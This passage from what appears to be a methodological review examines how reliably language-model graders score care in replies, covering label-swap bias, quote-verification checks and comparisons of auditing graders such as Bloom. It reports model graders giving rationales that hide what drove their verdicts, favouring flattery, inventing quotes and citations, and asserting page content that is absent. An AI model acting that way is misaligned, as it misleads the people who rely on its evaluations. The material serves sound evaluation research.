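| Which response is better? | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant? | A or B | 3.4 points |

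Bellibatlu and colleagues had set two points as the smallest loss worth caring about. After they accounted for how models from the same developer tend to behave alike, only the losses on the first two tasks were clearly larger than that.

Most of the extra loss for coherence comes from the five-point scale. Reducing the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" cut the loss to 7.4 points. Most disagreements were also between neighbouring scores. Someone who rates care from 1 to 5 should probably expect a loss closer to the one for coherence than the one for accuracy, and should give almost no weight to a one-point difference on a single reply.

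The same formula shows how noise can hide a dependence on wording. If a grader answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time under one wording and 60 per cent under the other, it loses only nine points of agreement, although its rate of "yes" answers differs by 30 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent tool that passed it items in batches of fifty. Its agreement with itself on identical prompts dropped from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent, so the accompanying fall in its loss on coherence, from 20.6 points to 12.4, may not be an improvement.

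Averages over many texts are much steadier. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 120 combinations of model, prompt and settings. On a seven-point scale, two combinations picked at random differed by an average of 0.09 points for sentiment and 0.22 for toxicity. This is compatible with the losses above, because changes to individual scores partly cancel out in an average.

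The tone of the instructions usually matters little, with occasional exceptions. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied the politeness of prompts asking models to grade relevance. Only DeepSeek responded systematically, becoming stricter at both ends of the politeness scale, and the rankings of results barely changed for any model. However, one phrasing cut the kappa of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.45 to 0.27, while other phrasings at the same level of politeness did not. A researcher who tries only one prompt can't tell whether its wording has such an effect.

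The instability of coherence ratings seems to conflict with Shergadwala's comparison of objective and subjective instructions. Repeated verdicts on the career statements matched 99.30 per cent of the time for objective questions, such as whether the text named at least two of the person's skills, and slightly more often for questions about tone, such as whether it showed empathy. The total score on the objective questions varied nearly fifty times as much from run to run as the total on the tone questions.

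Shergadwala asked yes-or-no questions and never changed the prompt, which makes agreement easy. He raises the possibility that the graders defaulted to "yes" and invented justifications for it. He could have tested this by rewriting some of the statements to remove the empathy.

The rationales give some reason to doubt that a grader's verdict depends on the words it cites. When the question was whether a statement felt action-oriented, a grader might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, and the most common rationale covered only 35 per cent of runs. For the question about named skills, it covered 92 per cent. Many words could make a text feel action-oriented, so the variation may not indicate a problem. It may also mean that the grader reaches a verdict first and then produces a rationale to fit it.

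### False labels and the reasons graders give

False labels test more directly whether a model's stated reason is the real one. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers to a question or two short stories and briefly give a reason. They used 100 pairs of each. They added a made-up statement about each text below the pair, such as that it was written in 2025 or in 1950, then swapped the statements and asked again.

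GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times out of 100 when it was labelled 2025 and 42 times when it was labelled 1950. At least 30 verdicts must therefore have changed, though the wording of both answers stayed the same. The graders also tended to favour texts with an "expert" or "human" label over texts labelled as written by a language model or of unknown origin. They never mentioned a label in their reasons, citing clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

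*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six graders and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results below include some of the largest shifts and the clearest exceptions.

| Labels swapped | Grader | Texts | Shift towards the first label | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | GPT-4o | Answers | 30 points | 0% |
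| 2025 / 1950 | Qwen3 235B | Answers | 32 points | 57% |
| 2025 / 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Human / language model | Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Educated / uneducated | Qwen3 235B | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black / white | Qwen3 235B | Answers | −3 points | 46% |

Gender labels had almost no effect on any grader, and no grader mentioned them in its reasons. Across all the labels, verdicts shifted by an average of 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, and graders mentioned the labels in their reasons 2 per cent of the time for stories and 10 per cent for factual answers. This is discouraging for grading care, which is closer to literary quality than to factual accuracy in how much it depends on judgement.

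These shifts may differ in size for current graders, because all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The second study doesn't independently confirm the first, since its figures for GPT-4o with the date labels are identical to the first study's. Some of the labels could also be fair evidence for a grader to use. For example, an explanation of a scientific question from 1950 may be out of date, though it is harder to defend marking down a short story for its age.

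Even if it was fair to weigh the date, GPT-4o could have mentioned doing so, but it never mentioned it. The answer format may be partly responsible. The researchers asked for the choice before the reason, so the reason can't have contributed to the choice. Asking for the reason first, as Shergadwala did, would remove that problem, but the reasons would probably still omit some of what influenced the choice. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that reasoned before answering followed a hint in the prompt but rarely mentioned it.

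In the last row of the table, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half its reasons, although swapping the ethnicity labels had almost no effect on its choices. Together, the first and last rows show that a model's explanation can omit a factor that influenced its verdict or mention one that had little effect.

An explanation is therefore a poor record of why a grader gave a score, but it can still be a useful argument for the score. If a grader gives "Call me tonight if you want to talk" a 4 and cites the offer to talk, a person can judge whether the offer deserves a 4. To learn whether the offer produced the 4, a researcher has to delete it and run the grader again, just as replacing the rule in the prompt shows whether the grader was following that rule. Reading more explanations won't help. In *The Silent Judge*, none of GPT-4o's explanations gave any sign that dates mattered.

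### Flattery, emotional tone and plain speech

Few researchers have run this kind of experiment on care. The closest well-controlled evidence is about flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each question, they wanted two answers that differed only in how much they flattered the user.

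If a model rewrote an answer to add flattery, the rewriting would also leave other traces that the original answer lacked. So the researchers had the model rewrite the flattering version again to remove the flattery, then compared the two rewrites, since both had been through rewriting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Human judges, three per pair, chose it about half the time, so on the whole they didn't favour it. They may not have cared about the flattery, or it may have put off as many of them as it pleased.

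*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested the effect of emotional tone, using answers to maths and science questions that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The study compared ordinary model graders with "typed decision models", most of which are language models retrained to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When the better of two answers was rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99 to 42 per cent. The language models of 2026 were less biased across the tests as a whole, though the same prompts tended to mislead both kinds of grader.

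Some of those changed verdicts may have been reasonable. Both answers in each pair were correct, the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent, and an angry tone may make a proof less clear. A changed verdict would be even weaker evidence of error when grading care, because anger or cheerfulness is out of place in a maths solution but may be right in a message to a friend.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had seven graders score answers with various added cues, including sentiment. Cues expected to lower the score had a substantial effect, while those expected to raise it had a negligible one. This is compatible with the results on flattery, because a preference too slight to change a score can still decide which of two nearly identical answers a grader picks. If graders of care behave the same way, a cold phrase may lower a reply's score more than a warm phrase raises it.

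Plain replies do score poorly when language models grade counselling. Trained counsellors often say very little ("uh-huh", "I see", "that sounds difficult") to keep a client talking. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) collected nearly 900 moments from Chinese, Japanese and English sessions in which a human counsellor did this, and had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grade the replies. The models used a published rubric for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, with a highest possible average of 2.25.

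| Reply | Quality, Chinese | Quality, Japanese | Risk of interrupting (0–5), Chinese | Risk of interrupting (0–5), Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human counsellor | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, no special instruction | 2.23 | 2.12 | 3.62 | 2.81 |

The two graders gave GPT-5.4's long replies nearly full marks for quality. But when asked how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, they gave the long replies poor scores and the counsellors' replies nearly perfect ones. They could detect the virtue of a short reply when asked about it, but the quality rubric rewards comprehensiveness and didn't cover that virtue. Qi's comparison isn't a controlled rewording, because the replies differ in length and content as well as style, but it shows that a low score for plain care can come from the rubric rather than from the grader's reading of the text.

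The closest experiment on care changed the meaning and kept the warmth constant. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, wrote 16 pairs of replies to people in distress. Both replies in a pair had the same empathic opening and closing, but the middle of one described what that particular person was going through, while the middle of the other contained a general acknowledgement. A classifier trained to rate how much understanding a reply conveys scored the specific reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance.

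The classifier is a smaller, specialised model, so this is weak evidence of how a general model grader would do on the same pairs. *SPLIT* (2026), a study of English and Ukrainian replies, offers suggestive evidence that panels of graders rely on surface signs of empathy, but this is an inference from how little the scores changed between languages, and the study didn't vary the wording.

### When tone is part of the care

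One objection to treating warmth as mere wording is that warm phrases can also carry meaning. "My heart breaks for you" tells the woman that her friend is upset on her behalf. Deleting it removes some of the expressed care, so a valid grader should lower the reply's score at least a little.

This problem appears in published rewrites. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) used GPT-4o to make chatbot answers warmer, "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend", and then to remove the warmth while keeping the information. The researchers used the rewrites to train models, which only required keeping the facts constant. But the warm versions included emotional validation, which many rubrics count as care. The researchers didn't intend the two versions to express equal care, and their hand check of 100 rewrites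 couldn't show that they did, only that GPT-4o had followed its instructions.

With human ratings of the same replies, the researcher needs to assume only that wording should affect the grader about as much as it affects people, not that it should have no effect. Suppose people score the four replies to the woman who lost her job as follows.

| Reply | Grader | People |
|---|---|---|
| Warm words, care | 9 | 9 |
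| Plain words, care | 6 | 8 |
| Warm words, no care | 7 | 4 |
| Plain words, no care | 2 | 2 |
| Average effect of meaning | 3 | 5.5 |
| Average effect of wording | 4 | 1.5 |

People also give some credit for warm words, but only 1.5 points, so the other 2.5 points the grader gives are error. The grader also underrates the difference in meaning by 2.5 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise compared the graders' preference for flattery with people's preference rather than with an even split.

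The raters shouldn't know which version is which. They can also judge separately whether two versions make the same offers and claims, which would catch a rewrite that accidentally dropped "Have you eaten?" Errors like this do go unnoticed. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark in which one rewording had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so graders that answered correctly looked inconsistent. They checked the current version's rewordings with a program and printed all of them, but no independent person or model judged whether each pair asks the same question.

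A human check can also fail because the raters don't see the difference. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare eight pairs of replies built to differ in understanding and eight built to differ in warmth. They picked the intended reply in 21 of 47 comparisons for understanding and 23 of 42 for warmth, about what guessing would give, so Jisun drew no conclusions from the panel's other ratings. The result also weakens the case against the classifier, because the understanding pairs may differ less than intended. Trained raters might do better.

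A researcher can change a reply's meaning without changing its words, because the meaning depends on the message it answers. For example, "Call me tonight if you want to talk" becomes less considerate if the researcher adds a line to the original message in which the sender says that phone calls make her panic. The reply's wording can't explain a lower score, since it hasn't changed. The added line might lower scores simply because it is gloomy, so a second version of the message should instead add an equally gloomy line that has nothing to do with phones.

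Jisun ran a cruder check of this kind on a classifier for warmth, which separated replies to emotional messages from replies to factual questions. Replacing every message with the same placeholder barely changed how well it separated them. That may be acceptable for warmth, but a grader of care that worked the same way would give "Call me tonight" a 4 whether or not the woman had just said that she can't bear the phone.

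## Checking that a quoted passage exists, and what the check leaves open

Researchers often ask graders for quotes so that a person can see which words a score is supposed to rest on. A program can then check that those words occur in the text, but it can't check the score this way. A grader can quote "Call me tonight" correctly even if it would give those words a 4 whatever the woman had written.

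Language models sometimes invent quotes. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, describes a test in which other researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot to analyse a set of interviews. Copilot returned eight quotes, of which it had made up seven and altered one. De Paoli blames the test's design, because the researchers gave Copilot more than twenty interviews and every step of the analysis in a single prompt. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for sources made instruction-trained open-weight models much more likely to cite works that don't exist. Those models were citing from memory, which is harder than copying from a text in the prompt, but the result is a reason to check the quotes when a grader has been told to supply them.

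### How the search works

A typical check has five steps.

1. The grader returns a score, a quote and the number of the message that contains it.
2. A program searches that message for the quote, character by character.
3. If it finds nothing, it converts both texts to a standard form (lower case, plain quotation marks, one kind of dash, single spaces, no formatting symbols) and searches again.
4. If the quote contains an ellipsis, the program splits it there and looks for the pieces in their original order.
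5. If all of this fails, it marks the quote as not found and passes it to a person.

The matching rules are close to those in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which checked quotes from medical guidelines. When a quote contains an ellipsis, their program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones, presumably because a piece like "you" would match almost anywhere.

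The friend's reply was "I'm so sorry. After eleven years! Call me tonight if you want to talk, any hour." Here is how the program would treat five possible quotes from it.

| Quote from the grader | Result |
|---|---|
| "Call me tonight if you want to talk" | Exact match |
| "i'm so sorry. after eleven years!" | Match once the program ignores capitals |
| "I'm so sorry … Call me tonight" | Match with a marked omission |
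| "Ring me tonight if you want to talk" | Not found, although the meaning is the same |
| "They let me go this morning" | Not found in the reply, but found if the program searches the whole exchange |

A match shows that the words appear in the text. If the program searched only the friend's messages, it also shows that they appear in a message the friend sent. The check takes almost no computation, gives the same result every time, and lets a reviewer go straight to the passage.

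### Real quotes that fail the search

When a search for a quoted passage fails, the grader usually hasn't invented the passage. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help professionals break their own codes of ethics. A model grader read a clause from a code, a request and the chatbot's answer, and decided whether the answer conflicted with the clause. In 1,343 verdicts, the grader found that the answer violated a prohibition, and for each one it had to quote a fragment of the answer.

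| What the search found | Quotes | Running share of all quotes |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | 837 | 0.623 |
| The same words, once the program ignored Markdown symbols | 288 | 0.838 |
| A shortened or reordered version of words in the answer | 133 | 0.937 |
| Nothing | 85 | |

Chatbots format text with Markdown symbols, such as asterisks for bold type. The grader left these symbols out when it copied passages, so a strict search missed 288 quotes that were in the text. The strict search alone would have made 38 per cent of the quotes look faulty, though only 6 per cent were absent. Even under the more lenient count, the share of quotes found was just below the 0.95 target that Anichkov and colleagues had set.

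The 133 shortened or reordered quotes are harder to classify, because a small omission can reverse the meaning. A program that allows one missing word will match "I'm sorry I missed your call" to "I'm not sorry I missed your call". The program can safely ignore asterisks, but a person should look at any quote that matches only when words are ignored.

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, reports a much larger check. A model read encyclopedia entries on about 410,000 plants and animals and extracted traits such as size and preferred temperature, with a quote for each. A program then searched for the 5,427,588 quotes and found 90.12 per cent word for word. Excluding one trait, a species' status under the CITES treaty on wildlife trade, raises the figure to 93.49 per cent, because the model often took its evidence for that trait from a field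 the program didn't search. The program also missed quotes that contained quotation marks, because the database stored those marks with an extra backslash. According to Wang, every stored quote had already passed an exact-match filter during extraction, so most of the later failures probably come from differences between the filter and the later search rather than from the model.

A failed search for a quoted passage is a reason to look again rather than reject the score. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) wrote a strict program to trace numbers in AI-written research papers to the files they came from. People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they could also trace 57 per cent of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72 per cent in another. Discarding every verdict whose quote wasn't found would also remove more verdicts on chatbots that use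 a lot of formatting, which could distort a comparison between chatbots.

### Matches that mean little

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in those papers existed somewhere in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that tested only whether a number occurred in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers.

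In a conversation, a grader can make the equivalent mistake by crediting one speaker with another's words. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My sister said she'd drive up tonight and stay the week." If the program searches the whole transcript, the grader can cite "she'd drive up tonight and stay the week" as evidence of the chatbot's care, and the quote will pass the check. Searching only the chatbot's messages prevents this, unless those messages repeat the user's words. Email replies often repeat the earlier message because many mail programs paste it underneath, so the researcher has to remove that text first.

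An ellipsis can even reverse a passage's meaning. From "I do worry about the rent, not how you're coping", a grader could quote "I do worry about … how you're coping". Both pieces appear in the original, in the right order, and each is longer than ten characters. Limiting how much text an ellipsis may skip wouldn't help, because this one skips only three words. Allowing no omissions within a sentence is safer.

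### Whether the quote supports the claim

Zhang and colleagues had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions, which another model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections of the guidelines and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote for every claim.

Every quote Claude Opus 5 gave passed the search, and 98.0 per cent of its 658 claims had at least one quote. But the quotes fully supported only 37.1 per cent of the claims.

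| Model | Claims with a real quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported, revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

The existence check can't tell the first four models apart, although GPT-5-mini's quotes fully supported more than twice as many claims as Kimi K3's.

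Of Opus 5's 645 claims with a real quote, only two had no support from the quote, but 399 had only partial support. Usually, a partly supported claim contained a detail that was missing from the quote. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week. The quote covered the aspirin and the dose but not the week. Less often, a claim made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did. Opus 5 also wrote long sentences, which are harder to support in full, but length was only part of the reason. Among claims of under 25 words with a real quote, Opus 5 fully supported 59.3 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for GPT-5.4.

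A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the quotes supported the claim. It saw the question, the claim and the quotes. Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts. To validate the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, was 0.858 and 0.810, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.853).

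Where the researchers disagreed with the judge, they mostly found it too strict. Both accepted all 30 of the pairs that it had called fully supported. Of the 30 that it had called partly supported, one researcher considered four fully supported and the other considered five. If the judge was equally strict with Opus 5, the true figure would be about 45 to 47 per cent instead of 37.1. This correction is rough because it depends on few pairs, which came from a mixture of models. Two further runs of the whole experiment gave 43.4 and 43.2 per cent. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge than DeepSeek, found full support for 29.6 per cent of Opus 5's claims with a real quote, compared with DeepSeek's 37.8 per cent. On all of these figures, more than half of the claims lacked full support.

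Some of the shortfall came from the instruction, which asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5 rose to 54.0 per cent. They also had DeepSeek search the guideline sections for the missing details. It returned a passage for 316 of 345 claims, which would raise the supported share to 85.1 per cent. That figure is less reliable than the others because a program checked only that the new passages existed, and no separate judge assessed whether they supplied the missing details.

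The grader that gave the friend's reply a 4 left the same kind of gap. Its rationale made four points, but its quote, "Call me tonight if you want to talk", supports only the point about the offer to talk. A grader should give a separate quote for each part of its rationale that a quote could support.

### The right topic on the wrong page

A passage on the right topic can mislead a model that judges whether a source supports a claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. Verma left some citations intact, replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in others, and changed only the page number in the rest. Fourteen model configurations then read the legal passage and the cited text, and decided whether the text supported the claim.

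| Change to the citation | Errors caught, court opinions | Errors caught, briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

One claim quoted a case as holding that courts must analyse statements in context. The page GPT-5 received was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a sentence about context that wasn't on the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote in its rationale that the page expressly stated something it didn't.

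A few of the wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance. When three legal analysts labelled a small sample, they agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time. That level of disagreement is too low to explain detection rates below 60 per cent.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. When the legal passage contained a direct quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the wrong page in 92 per cent of cases. It therefore makes sense to search for the quote first and, only if it is found, ask a model whether the page supports the passage.

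Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because its topic was right. With this prompt, the models caught more wrong pages but also rejected more good citations. Verma concludes that it made them more likely to reject citations in general, rather than better at telling good ones from bad. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 19 points more of the wrong pages in court opinions but rejected 25 points more of the valid citations. It seems to understate the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 points more of the wrong pages and rejected only one point more of the valid citations.

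In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 that could search legal databases. The agent caught 95.2 per cent of misquotations (a word or two has changed but the meaning hasn't), 83.2 per cent of misrepresentations (the case doesn't support the claim) and 52.8 per cent of wrong page numbers, though it sometimes lacked the page information it needed. Its overall recall of 84.4 per cent and F1 score of 55.0 imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

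A judge that grades care by matching topics would make similar mistakes. It might accept "Losing a job after eleven years is a major life event" as evidence of care because the sentence is about the woman's loss, even if the message goes on to sell her a pension plan.

### Swapping the rule

Even a quote that supports the verdict may not have produced it, since a grader's stated reasons can hide what influenced its decision. To test whether the grader's verdicts depended on the rule, Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that it had judged to violate a clause, replaced the clause with a different one, and ran the grader again on the same answers.

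Switching to a clause from another profession's code changed 91.3% of the verdicts to "not violated", compared with 68.7% for a new clause from the same code as the original. Random variation can't explain the changes, because three runs with the original clause gave identical verdicts on all 300 answers.

The lower figure may still reflect accurate grading, because clauses in one code often overlap. In a blind reading of 30 of the same-code pairs, nine of the new clauses did apply to the case, so a perfect grader might have changed only about 70 per cent of its verdicts, close to what this one did. None of 30 clauses from other professions applied, so a perfect grader should have changed nearly all of its verdicts in that test. This one kept 26 out of 300, which suggests that nearly a tenth of its verdicts there depended on something other than the clause.

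The test doesn't show that the grader applied the clauses correctly. Anichkov and colleagues measured that separately by comparing the grader with specialists, and found a kappa of 0.839 for violations. The test also started only from violation verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a new clause could turn an acceptable answer into a violation.

To test a rubric for care, a researcher could replace "expresses care for the person" with "gives clear travel directions" and grade the same replies again. If "Call me tonight if you want to talk" still gets a 4 with the same quote as evidence, the score reflects the general quality of the reply rather than the rubric.

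### Kind words that aren't kind

All the quotes below would pass an exact search of the right person's messages.

| Quote | What the quote leaves out |
|---|---|
| "You're a wonderful friend, truly" | The writer has just found out that the friend passed on her secret |
| "I would cross an ocean to sit beside you" | The user asked the chatbot to play a sailor in a love story |
| "I'm always here for you" | The sentence goes on: "is what my brother said, and then he blocked my number" |
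| "Stay with us as long as you need" | Ten messages later: "Actually, we need the room back by Friday" |
| "That sounds really hard" | The other 29 replies are about an unpaid invoice |

The rest of the sentence is enough to expose the brother's promise, but recognizing the sarcasm requires knowing about an earlier event, which the transcript may not mention. The sailor's line could be a fair example of how well the chatbot writes affection, but it is poor evidence of care for the user.

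The last row is a problem of selection. Suppose a chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of including a stock phrase of sympathy in any one reply, whatever the user has said. The chance of at least one such phrase in 30 replies is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

A grader that looks for the best evidence of care will find a real quote in about four out of five of these conversations. A single quote is weaker evidence when the transcript is longer, because the grader has more lines to choose from. This also applies to the messages that Petri's grader cites to support a high score in a long audit.

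Graders can favour one side even when given evidence for both. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave models factual claims with evidence that human annotators had collected, and allowed four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. A panel of three models chose "supported" or "refuted" for 18.7 per cent of the 150 claims that the annotators had labelled conflicting. Four newer models, tested individually, did so for 21.3 to 48.0 per cent of the claims. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence contained a general refutation and a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

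The prompt had explained in detail when to answer "conflicting" and given three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the four newer models chose a side for 59 to 64 per cent of the conflicting claims. Nobody has independently confirmed the annotators' "conflicting" labels, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable. The models also chose a side at broadly similar rates when the correct answer was "not enough evidence", so they may have a general tendency to choose a side rather than a particular difficulty with conflicting evidence.

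A conversation that is kind in places and cruel in others poses a similar problem. If the rubric has only a 1-to-5 scale, a grader can give a 4 and quote the kind part, or a 2 and quote the cruel part. The rubric should require quotes from both parts and include a "mixed" label for cases where an average would hide the difference.

### When there is nothing to quote

The friend's reply to the news of the lost job, "Can you still drive me to the airport on Friday?", deserves a 1. A grader can quote it and the quote will pass the check, but the same words would be harmless on another day. The reply is uncaring because of what it leaves out, which a grader cannot quote.

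One passage can prove that a text contains an offer of help, but someone has to read the whole text to prove that it contains none, because a single overlooked offer would make that claim false. Simple searches are a poor substitute for reading. A program could confirm that a reply contains no question mark, but the writer can ask after someone without using one, as in "Tell me how you're holding up."

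The text must also be complete. Anichkov and colleagues told their grader that if an answer was cut off, it should count any violation in the visible text but not conclude that something was absent. Of the grader's 9,450 verdicts, 126 concerned answers that had been cut off, and 123 of those still reported that something was absent.

Requiring a quote for every score can make this worse. If a researcher discards verdicts without a valid quote, they will lose many findings that a reply lacked care, and care will look more common than it is. A grader that must produce a quote may also give a weak one. Wang's pipeline avoided that by letting the model leave a trait blank, which it did for 37 per cent of the candidates. But the high match rate covers only the quotes the model supplied, so it can't show whether the model overlooked traits that the entries described.

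When a grader reports that something is absent, it can instead name the missing behavior and cite the closest passage. For a claim that a chatbot never asked how the user was, it might cite "Is there anything else I can help you with today?" A reviewer can then decide whether that counts as asking. Scoring one message at a time also helps, because a reviewer can check a claim about a single short reply by reading it.

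### More context and a second judgement

The easiest improvement is to show the reviewer, human or model, more than the quote. The full message would show the brother's promise, and the start of the conversation usually contains the set-up for a role-play. To catch a retraction ten messages later, the reviewer also needs everything the same person wrote afterwards on the subject. If the conversation is short, it is simpler to supply the whole transcript.

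A support check has a second grader judge whether the quote justifies the score. To decide whether "You're a wonderful friend, truly" supports a 5 for care, the second grader has to work out whether the writer means it, which is what the original grader got wrong. If both graders are the same model, they may well make the same mistake.

The second judgement is still a narrower task than grading a transcript, and its accuracy is easier to measure. But the good results so far come from plainer material. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed closely with people on medical statements, where sarcasm is rare. Wang found that the quote supported the recorded trait in all 100 sampled cases, but Wang had built the pipeline and was the only rater, and the sample left out safety-related traits such as toxicity. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as their strict program,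 the model traced more of the genuine numbers than the program did but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

A support check for care therefore needs its own comparison with human ratings, on quotes chosen to be difficult. Researchers could make these quotes by adapting Verma's wrong-page test. They would take a reply that people agree is caring, replace the quote with another sentence that is by the same person and on the same subject but expresses no care, and see whether the judge rejects it as support.

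The other remedy is to have a model that hasn't seen the score search the transcript for the passage that most strongly contradicts it. Xu's results give some reason to think this would help. When asked afresh whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier chosen a side. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12 per cent of the cases where choosing a side had been correct.

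Making the models analyse the evidence before giving a verdict worked less well, correcting only about half of the errors. The strongest model improved mostly by calling more of the one-sided evidence conflicting. A search for coldness carries the same risk, because almost any long conversation contains a line like "I have to go now", and someone still has to decide whether the speaker was being dismissive or just had to leave.

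## Comparisons of scorer models

Having a second model check a grader's quotes, or search for evidence against its score, helps only if the second model interprets text accurately. Researchers test this by having several models grade texts that people have already labelled. For the behaviours that auditors of AI systems look for, the most relevant comparison comes from Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025 as a companion to Petri. Petri scores a conversation on dozens of criteria, whereas Bloom measures one behaviour that the researcher describes. Bloom generates scenarios meant to bring out that behaviour, runs the conversations with the model being tested, and has a grader model score each transcript from 1 to 10. Its main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

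### Forty transcripts and eleven graders

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, refined the grader's prompt by reading transcripts and correcting the mistakes they saw. Once the prompt was final, they hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had eleven models score them. Anthropic published the rank correlation between each model's scores and the human labels. The table shows the correlations for six of the models.

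| Grader | Rank correlation with human labels | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.51 |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation of a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ texts:

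$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

With 40 texts, the margin of error on $z$ is 0.32, and converting the two ends of the $z$ interval back to correlations gives the interval for $r$. For rank correlations, the true intervals are slightly wider.

Newer models have superseded all eleven, so this table is no longer a good guide for choosing a grader. It still shows how much models can differ when given the same prompt. Forty transcripts are enough to establish that Opus 4.1 followed these labels much better than GPT-5, o4-mini or GPT-OSS-120B.

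The order of the top two models is less certain. Their intervals overlap, but this doesn't rule out a significant difference, because both models scored the same transcripts and their scores correlated at 0.85. A test that accounts for this gives a $t$ of about 2.3, which would normally count as significant. But Opus 4.1 was the best of eleven, and the top result among many candidates is usually partly due to luck. If eleven graders all had a true correlation of 0.70 and independent errors, the highest result would typically be about 0.81.

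Forty transcripts are also too few to show which model is best for a particular behaviour, since each behaviour had only three or four. Narrowing the interval around 0.86 to about 0.05 either way would take roughly 110 transcripts of that behaviour.

A rank correlation also does not measure leniency, which matters for a tool that counts scores of 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues therefore grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on low and high scores. In the few cases where the model or the person scored a transcript low and the other scored it high, they found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were full of jargon, and others were borderline examples of the behaviour.

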